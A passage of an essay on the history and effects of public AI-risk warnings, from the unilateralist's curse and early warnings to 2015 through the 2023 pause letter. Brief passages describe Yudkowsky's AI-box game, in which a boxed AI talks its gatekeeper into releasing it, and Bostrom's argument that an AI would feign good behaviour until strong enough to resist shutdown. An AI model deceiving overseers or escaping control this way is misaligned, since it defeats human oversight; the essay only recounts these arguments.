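A handful of famous scientists who each know the world is listening might therefore restrain themselves fairly well. The finding gives less reason to expect restraint from the many laboratory employees and campaigners who could each set off a news story. But the participants were playing games for money or responding to imagined scenarios, and someone about to give up a career may think much longer before speaking.

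### Galileo and Ellsberg

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel out the curse. They concede that it is not at all clear that following the principle would have made history go better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also considered Galileo, who by their principle perhaps should have obeyed the Church. They called such implications "embarrassing for our argumentation".

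"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. If mavericks really have done more good than harm, it might have been luck. Many separate gambles on science may all have depended on knowledge being beneficial, and it happened to be. Or other pressures, such as deference to authority, may have made people so reluctant to act alone that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of boldness.

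These explanations lead to different advice. If mavericks were lucky, advocates today should still hold back more than they are inclined to. If the curse was offsetting too much conformity, asking them to hold back could make things worse, unless the pressure to conform has gone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that it remains, because dissenters still risk lawsuits and lost promotions, and others stay quiet out of loyalty to friends.

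The case for extra restraint in warning about AI probably depends on the speaker. A laboratory employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary and may lose friends, so most people in that position already have strong reasons to stay quiet. A celebrity or commentator whose audience enjoys alarming forecasts has much less to lose and may gain from making them, so the case for extra restraint is much stronger for them.

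Ellsberg's case also shows that it matters whose opinions count. Bostrom and colleagues point out that many people outside the government might have voted for the leak, even if those with access to the documents would not. Polls of Anthropic's staff and of the public might likewise produce different results on whether Coxon should have spoken. The staff know more about the technology and what the company is doing, but the public would share the consequences if the warning were true and nobody heard it.

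### When one objector decides

If a statement needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member decides. Suppose five organisations must all approve a joint statement with a true value of +1, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is 58%, rising to 97% with twenty organisations. These figures are the same as before, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, sometimes because it honestly disagrees with the others about what would help.

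A lone objector should therefore be as suspicious of her judgment as a lone enthusiast should be of his. If nineteen well-informed people who share her goals want to publish and she doesn't, she has probably overestimated the harm. She may still be right, especially if she knows something they don't, but then she can tell them what it is. An advocate can also ask others for their opinion before publishing without giving each of them a veto.

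People who object to an AI warning can seldom stop others from issuing it. Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute published it anyway. An objector has more power when the statement depends on their name. A joint promise by the leading laboratories to slow down, for example, would be worth much less if one of them refused to join. Objectors can also weaken a statement without blocking it. If each of twenty signatories insists on removing the sentence they like least, the remaining text may be inoffensive but give officials nothing to act on.

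Advocates probably notice a foolish article more often than they notice that one person has talked a group out of a useful statement. Colleagues can read the article, watch the reaction and complain about the author. An unpublished statement gets no public reaction, and the person who objected to it may well go on believing that they prevented a disaster.

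## What did the first public warnings, up to 2015, set in motion?

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to build superintelligence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* recounts that this goal soon changed. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, dates the change to 2005, after the institute's staff realised that a superintelligence might do people enormous harm or even wipe them out.

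Yudkowsky had begun arguing about the danger before then. In March 2002 he played an AI sealed inside a computer, while a volunteer, Nathan Russell, played the gatekeeper who was supposed to keep it there. They talked by text, and Russell let the AI out. A second gatekeeper did the same that July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky wanted to show that locking up a superintelligence would not make it safe, because it could talk its way out. But he never published the conversations, so everyone else had to take the result on trust.

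From 2006 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts. He made his best-known case in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that an AI that could improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, before anyone had learned to align it. He wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that it would have other uses for your atoms.

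The first public warnings had a small audience. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a first-person timeline, estimates that about twenty worried people lived around California's South Bay in 2009, with many more commenting on blogs. MIRI (2025) says that it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and turned to raising the alarm more recently. So public argument in the 2000s was probably meant more to find researchers and donors than to change public opinion. It did attract donors, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names the venture capitalist Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, as key early funders. MIRI's ideas also reached Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, who discussed them with its members on mailing lists for more than a decade.

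### From May 2014 to January 2015

Hawking was the first celebrity to warn the public about AI. On 1 May 2014 he published an article in *The Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer, had just opened, and the four urged readers not to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. They thought AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

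Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July. He argued that a system's intelligence reveals little about its goals. A machine might be brilliant at science and strategy and have no goal except making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to seek power, and to pretend to be well behaved until it was strong enough to stop. If one such system got far enough ahead, people might have no chance to correct their mistake. Bostrom did not claim to know when this would happen.

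In early August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." On 24 October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In the same answer he suggested national or international oversight, to make sure nobody did anything very foolish.

On 2 December, Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The interviewer had asked about his new communication software, which used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. Hawking said that such systems had already proved very useful, but that he feared machines that could match or surpass people.

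The Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who had worried about superintelligence for years, and kept reporters out so that everyone could speak freely. On 11 January the institute published an open letter whose signatories called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". An attached document listed possible topics, from the law on driverless cars to the control of systems smarter than people. The letter does not mention extinction. Hawking, Musk, Hinton, Bengio and DeepMind's founders signed it, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

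On 28 January, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he too was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and he expected the danger to come a few decades later.

These people had said different things, but later writers often quoted them together. In *Apocalypse A.I*, for example, Shermer puts Musk's tweet, Hawking's sentence to the BBC and Gates's remark side by side, then asks how "the AI apocalypse might unfold". A reader who saw their remarks only there would reasonably think Gates was predicting doom.

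### How the Terminator got into it

Journalists already had an image for such stories from the *Terminator* films, in which a self-aware military AI sends armed robots to kill people. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, later wrote that he had lost count of the articles about Hawking's warnings that were illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. CNET headlined its report on the January letter "Artificial intelligence experts sign open letter to protect mankind from machines". Some reporters were more careful. The *Financial Times*, for instance, reported that the letter covered the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

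The films misrepresent Bostrom's argument. They show hostile machines that people can shoot back at, whereas the machine Bostrom describes needs no hatred, consciousness or body, and people would probably notice the problem too late to fight it. Someone who has the films in mind will look for the danger in military robots and feel reassured when those robots are clumsy.

The speakers were partly to blame for this impression. In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, because the outcome could be dangerous, and he mentioned *Terminator* himself. Four months later he spoke of demons, which did nothing to correct the impression. Hawking and his co-authors had also started from a film, though they did so to say that the subject was serious.

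It is hard to say how common the killer-robot treatment was. The closest thing to a count is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), for which Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid people to classify thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. Coverage rose sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. But one newspaper can't represent the whole press, and the rise began five years before Hawking's or Musk's warnings. Horvathova's master's thesis at the London School of Economics examined science-fiction narratives in British news about AI as an existential risk, but it relied on a close reading of selected articles, which can't show how typical they were. The image was still in use in 2023, when TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* described the purpose of alignment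 as preventing "Terminator-like scenarios".

### How machine-learning researchers answered

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply in March 2015. He told a conference that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated one day, he said, but nobody had landed there yet.

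Ng was mostly answering the film, since Bostrom had never said that AI would turn evil. But Ng's point about timing also applied to Bostrom's version. If superintelligence was centuries away, there was little reason to work on the risk now. Russell answered that companies were already spending heavily to build superintelligence. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

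Both sides had surveys. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes one of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to become able to do most human jobs this century but thought it very difficult to predict when. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 80 leading researchers about superintelligence. About two-thirds expected it to take more than 25 years and a quarter said it would never come. Etzioni took this as a refutation of Bostrom. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the influence of Bostrom's book, its explanation of why superintelligence would be dangerous.

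The two surveys hardly conflict. Three-quarters of Etzioni's researchers thought superintelligence would arrive eventually, and Bostrom had not said it was close. The disagreement was about whether a danger more than 25 years off deserved attention yet. AI has advanced so quickly since 2015 that the comparison with Mars now looks much weaker.

Researchers also had reason to resent who was giving the warnings. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces the public warnings from 2014 to 2018 and calls the celebrities' knowledge of AI questionable, despite their achievements in other fields. Galanos's later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, argues that Hawking and Musk still influenced how policymakers discussed AI. The talk also describes researchers in the older tradition of symbolic AI as wary of another "AI winter", a period when AI funding dries up. People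 who had lived through one might well dislike any sensational forecast, including a frightening one.

It is unclear whether this damaged the field's credibility. Ng's joke shows that some researchers held the idea in contempt, but they may have done so already. The field did fail to convince one sympathetic listener, the *Vox* journalist Dylan Matthews. In 2015 he went to a San Francisco conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj retells how fanciful the talk of superintelligence seemed at the time, and says that Matthews now laments having got it so wrong. Matthews heard the arguments in person from people he otherwise respected, so film posters can't explain his reaction. The idea was strange, and a calmer presentation might not have helped much.

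### What the field gained

Four days after the institute published its letter, it announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July it awarded about $7 million, most of it from Musk, to 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications. This is the clearest mobilisation gain of the period. The warnings were not the only cause, because Musk had been discussing AI's dangers with Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, since about 2012. But the meeting and the letter gave him somewhere to send the money and gave university researchers a reason to apply for it.

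More researchers took up the subject too. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated parts of the worry as ordinary machine-learning problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that is the quickest way across the room. A fundraising appeal from MIRI lists leading AI researchers who had expressed concern about general AI, including Francesca Rossi at IBM, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI. The list also includes Shane Legg, who was worried before he helped to found DeepMind in 2010, so not everyone on it had become concerned recently.

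The January letter made the subject respectable largely because the signatories asked for so little. A researcher could sign it to support work on reliable software and have no opinion about extinction. LeCun signed, and later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity. So the list of names is poor evidence that leading scientists believed the warning. But the list probably made it safer for a young researcher to tell a supervisor that they wanted to work on the problem, which warnings from celebrities could not have done.

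### Did the warnings help to create DeepMind and OpenAI?

The most serious accusation against the early warnings is that they brought superintelligence closer. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, raised it in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. He cited quantum physicist Michael Nielsen's opinion that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to cause DeepMind and OpenAI to be created and to speed up AI in general. Berger complained that he had seen few people in the movement grapple with this possibility, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad.

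Berger's underlying worry resembles the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a thousand people read about a dangerous technology and 999 become more careful. If the last one decides to use it, and causing harm is much easier than preventing it, the publicity may have done more harm than good. With AI, that last reader might be rich and well-meaning, and conclude that the safest course is to build it first.

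Nielsen's claim needs correcting with regard to DeepMind. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in 2010, so Hawking's and Musk's statements in 2014 can't have caused it. Effective altruism got its name only in 2011, according to Campos and Schiff. That leaves the Singularity Institute as a possible cause. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. This was a private introduction rather than a public warning, but Yudkowsky could make it only because the institute had spent years attracting people like Thiel.

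The founders had different motives. Hassabis wanted to understand the universe. TianPan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which discusses a book about him, quotes him as saying that "doing science is like reading the mind of God". He would surely have tried to build AI without Yudkowsky's help, though in 2010 he might have struggled to find another investor for a company with no product. Legg did share Yudkowsky's fear, and told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. A comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* discusses a claim that Legg first heard of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger, as the commenter points out, so if the talk did inspire Legg, it did so by promoting AI.

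The accusation is much stronger for OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who became its chief executive, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk has said he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page was too relaxed about the danger. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December. Musk later gave it about $40 million, roughly four times his gift for safety research. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* relays a *New York Times* history's conclusion that the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build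 it".

Altman has also credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, and suggested that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Altman made that remark in 2023, when Yudkowsky was among his fiercest critics, and may have exaggerated for the irony. It therefore deserves less weight than the messages from 2015, when he had no such reason to exaggerate.

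Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's launch as a catastrophe. Big Think reports that he told the podcaster Ezra Klein it was "the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". In a 2023 interview he recalled a conference on AI disaster, apparently the one in Puerto Rico, where Musk's presence had made him hope that powerful people were finally taking notice. The result was OpenAI, whose founders hoped to share AI widely so that a few people would not control it. Yudkowsky thought this was nearly the worst possible response, because nobody knew how to make such a system safe, whoever owned it. He blames what Musk and the others did with the warning, though people sometimes read these remarks as a confession that his own warnings backfired. In the same interview he gave himself and MIRI some credit for the world not walking into the danger completely blind.

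Some such laboratories appeared without the warnings. Ng helped to start Google's deep-learning group in 2011, and he thought worrying about extinction was a distraction. Facebook opened its laboratory in 2013 with LeCun in charge. Both companies were reacting to the sudden success of neural networks, which owed nothing to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. So somebody would very likely have built powerful AI without the warnings, but it is less clear that they would have done so as soon. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google into a race to offer a kind of product it had been slow to release to the public. Without OpenAI, that race might have started a year or several years later.

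Defenders of the early warnings can also argue that somebody was going to lead the field, and that founders who had read Bostrom were better than founders who had never heard the argument about AI risk. DeepMind and OpenAI both hired safety researchers early, which a company interested only in advertising revenue might not have done. This defence is plausible for DeepMind but harder to defend for OpenAI, because fear of Google gave OpenAI's founders a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful.

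Whether the publicity did net harm depends partly on whether it sped up AI development more than safety research. If it brought powerful AI forward by two years and serious safety research forward by five, researchers gained three years to prepare, and if those numbers are reversed, they lost three. Nobody has good estimates of either, and the calculation only works if safety research does not itself speed up AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well-intentioned, hastens progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, some of the research that Musk paid for in 2015 may also have added to the danger.

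## What did the 2023 pause letter gain and cost?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 was easy to sign because it asked for little beyond more research. Eight years later, the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked the leading AI companies to pause their most important work. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public, on 14 March 2023. The pause letter is dated 22 March, and newspapers reported on it a week later.

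### What the signatories wanted

The signatories asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if companies did not agree quickly. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and continue other research. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

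The signatories gave their reasons as four questions. They asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, let machines take all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. The letter never mentions extinction, though the last two questions come close. The signatories also cited OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and answered, "That point is now."

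The letter's other requests got much less attention than the pause. They included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated material, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter's main request left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined, and its six-month pause was too short to set up a regulator. The Future of Life Institute responded to both points on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training. It conceded that the other reforms would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would help create the political will for them.

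### Who wrote it and who signed

According to the same FAQ, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. The other signatories had no part in writing it and first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and executives in the weeks before publication. So many people saw the text beforehand, but nearly all of them could only sign it or decline.

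The drafters made at least one factual mistake. An early version that reached the press described GPT-5 as already in training, but Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training it and would not for some time. The published letter omits the claim.

Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Two days later there were more than 1,800. By mid-April The Next Web put the number above 26,000, and it had passed 30,000 by September. The institute's page now shows 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 within two months, perhaps because they counted names nobody had yet checked.

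Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories to find out what they believed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong.

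They signed anyway to draw attention to their concerns about AI, which included disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risk more seriously. Only about a quarter of those contacted took part, and people with complicated reasons may have been more willing to explain them. Even so, the replies make it hard to assume that all 30,000 signatories wanted a pause, let alone that they all feared extinction.

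### False names and unwilling sources

The institute had planned to release the letter under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early. Pranksters then added false signatures before the institute had a proper system for checking them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two of these, in the names of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute said on 31 March that it had improved its process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. Its staff now verify email addresses, filter out duplicates and review every published signature.

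The institute could delete the embarrassing fake names, but it had more trouble with the researchers whose work it had cited. The letter's first sentence states that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a note lists twelve supporting works. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru protested that the letter said nearly the opposite of their paper. According to ForkLog, she said one of the paper's main points was that claiming these models have human-competitive intelligence is among their biggest harms.

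Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work was on the same list, objected for a different reason. Her paper had argued that AI already in use could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do this. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't justify citing *Stochastic Parrots*, because the sentence that cites it contains the phrase its authors rejected. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the institute had also cited, stood by the letter.

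On 31 March the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors published a joint reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harm to what people and companies are already doing with automated systems. It calls for rules on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. The four were not surprised that the Future of Life Institute had written such a letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

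The institute said in its FAQ that it was concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and other rules that address them. But the critics were right about the emphasis of the letter itself, which covers propaganda and unemployment but does not mention discrimination. Both groups wanted audits, watermarks and legal liability, yet they spent the week arguing about "digital minds". Gebru and her colleagues already distrusted people who warn about superintelligence, so the letter probably didn't create this quarrel, but it gave them a strong reason to object in public and an example of careless citation to criticize.

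As the letter's most visible signatory, Musk also drew criticism to it that had little to do with the text. Dori-Hacohen called it "pretty rich" that he had signed a warning about untruth, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* raised the suspicion that a pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors, some of whose staff had signed, caught up. Tegmark found such suspicions "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no role in the drafting. But the Musk Foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving it about €3.5 million, and in July 2023 Musk announced an AI company of his own. Reuters and PC Gamer both put Musk's name in their headlines but not Bengio's, although Bengio had advised on the text.

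### Did it make people readier to speak?

Six months later, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid to say so in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers". He said his key goal had been to make them feel safe asking whether to slow down, and that he had never expected an immediate pause.

In April and May, before the six months were up, the early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec much the same as Tegmark, which is evidence against the suspicion that he chose this goal after the other one had failed. The FAQ of 31 March calls a pause by the competing companies "the central hope", but people can hope for something they don't expect. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his opinion on record (Mollman 2023, *Elon Musk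 ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed, says the six months were there "for concreteness, to get the discussion going".

More prominent people spoke up afterwards. Hinton left Google in May. At the end of that month Altman, who had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction (Meyer 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford and another signatory, thinks the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in politics without seeming fringe, moved enough for politicians to discuss AI's harms. He and Häggström defend the letter in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*.

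The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were frightening people at the same time. Someone who first spoke about AI risk in May 2023 may have been encouraged by the letter or alarmed by using GPT-4. Tegmark also cites polls in which most Americans favoured some kind of slowdown, but those can't distinguish between the two causes either. His claim is more plausible for academics and politicians, who could now point to a list of respectable signatories, than for company executives, who had their own reasons to talk about regulation.

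Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. "It hurts the cause," he said in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. He argued that the letter's authors had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need, and accused them of "virtue signaling" by acting as if they alone cared about humanity.

Hoffman had a company to protect, but his complaint has some merit. A developer who learned that neither Musk nor Tegmark had expected anyone to pause might well conclude that the request was insincere and take the next one less seriously. However, researchers at Google's DeepMind signed the letter, and two months later the heads of the largest laboratories signed a blunter one-sentence statement about extinction. Developers might still have thought less of the institute while taking the danger more seriously. Hoffman offered no survey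 of developers' opinions from before and after the letter, so his claim remains one well-connected person's impression.

### Brussels, Washington and London

Supporters of the letter credit it with a good deal of government action. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House as having come "since then". The timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused them.

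The best evidence is *A call to action on very powerful AI* (European Parliament, 2023), an April statement in which twelve members from five political groups, including both of the AI Act's lead negotiators, responded to the letter by name. They shared some of the institute's concerns and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", but accepted the letter's core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised to write rules into the Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. They also asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a world summit.

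This document shows that the people writing the law had read the letter and felt they should answer it, but not that they would have left foundation models out without it. The twelve wrote that the spread and rapid improvement of powerful AI had prompted them to rethink. EU governments had already agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. The institute had also been lobbying for this since the Commission first proposed the law, as its policy director, Mark Brakel, told Hurst (2023) in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*. So if the institute did influence the Act, its lobbying may deserve more credit than the letter. The letter may still have hurried the negotiators or made strict rules easier to defend.

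The statement also shows that the letter both helped and hurt its cause with the same audience. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two lead negotiators, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News, but treated it as another sign that the subject needed attention. He evidently discounted what the signatories said but still acted on part of it.

The letter came up in Washington on 19 April, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on military uses of AI (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Senator Mike Rounds described the signatories as "fairly well-respected" but rejected their request. He thought it was a greater risk to stop while America's rivals leapt ahead, and he asked the three witnesses whether other countries would ever agree to a break.

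All three opposed a pause. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" and was unsure how anyone would use the time. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days". Josh Lospinoso, who ran a cybersecurity company, called a pause unworkable. The signatories had described a reckless race between companies, but within a month senators were discussing a race between countries, which made a pause look like surrender.

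Earlier in the same hearing, Matheny had recommended licensing powerful models and requiring companies to report large training runs, which is close to what the signatories wanted from governments. He also said that the strongest argument for a pause was to give laboratories time to secure their models against theft. Someone who thought a pause unworkable could therefore support most of the letter's other proposals. But without the call for a pause, those proposals might never have reached a senator. Perilli, a technology executive in Struckman and Kupiec's sample, thought the letter was the only way to get so much attention.

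The letter did not cause that hearing, which was about the Pentagon. Tegmark credits the letter with Senate hearings in general. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of private forums on AI that autumn, and Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, thanks him for the chance to speak at one in October. The invitation suggests at least that the letter had not made its organiser unwelcome.

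A week later Biden signed an executive order that required companies to share safety test results with the government. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) lists the order among the year's achievements. Anthony Aguirre runs the institute and organised the letter, but he cites nothing that connects the letter to the order. A recommendation by Matheny, a former White House official, has a more direct connection. In April he had proposed using the Defense Production Act for this purpose, and the order relied on that law, which lets the president direct private industry in the name of national security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

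Aguirre also lists the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries agreed to cooperate on AI safety. The twelve members of the European Parliament had asked Brussels and Washington, not Britain, for a summit, and Aguirre cites no document showing that Britain was responding to them or to the letter. However, one of the letter's signatories, the investor Ian Hogarth, became chair of the British government's AI taskforce that June. Signing did not stop ministers from appointing him, but that doesn't mean they chose him because of it.

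The Future of Life Institute's FAQ claims two smaller effects. It says that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to press governments to adopt its ethical principles for AI, and that an advocacy group asked American regulators that week to stop OpenAI from releasing new models. In September the institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* noted that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had mentioned extinction in her annual address. But she was quoting the one-sentence statement from May, which suggests that a short text about extinction was more useful to her than a longer one about a pause.

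### No pause

No laboratory paused, as the institute admitted in the same newsletter, adding that competition between the companies had, if anything, intensified. Within six months, Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2. Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun, but the companies' race had begun before the letter, and there is no sign that the letter sped it up.

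The letter could have slowed AI labs slightly without anyone noticing. Reiner believed it had, but admitted that nobody could know. Altman's remark about GPT-5 makes it even harder to tell, because OpenAI would not have been training a successor to GPT-4 for part of the six months even without the letter.

Hendrycks thinks that a voluntary pause could not have worked, because a company that stopped would lose its advantage to competitors who might be less scrupulous. He told Analytics India Magazine that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it too careless, and that within two years they were racing too. He would prefer that governments build a "pause button" they could press if AI began to look much more dangerous. The signatories had asked for government action as a fallback, so he is mainly arguing for reversing the order of the letter's requests.

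Some signatories were disappointed early. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, complained in September 2023 of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Bengio was more positive and called the growing alarm the correct reaction. By March 2024 Aguirre had concluded that the companies were committed mainly to speed and that safety would have to come from outside them. He had already called their voluntary promises to the White House "not nearly up to the task".

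In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The institute lists more than 134,000 signatures for the statement, over four times as many as for the pause letter. The stricter request evidently did not deter people from signing, though by then the institute had a larger audience and AI had advanced well beyond GPT-4.

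It has also become easier for people inside the industry to propose slowing down, as the employees' petition of July 2026 and Amodei's appeal that September show. This fits Tegmark's account of what he was trying to achieve, but three more years of rapid progress could have produced the same change without him. When world leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for a slower and better coordinated race, the institute welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions. In 2023 a lead negotiator of the AI Act had found the idea of a pause alarmist, but by 2026 a pause could also be criticized as too weak. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) dismisses a June 2026 proposal for a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause as "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse".

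## What did the calls to shut AI down gain and cost?

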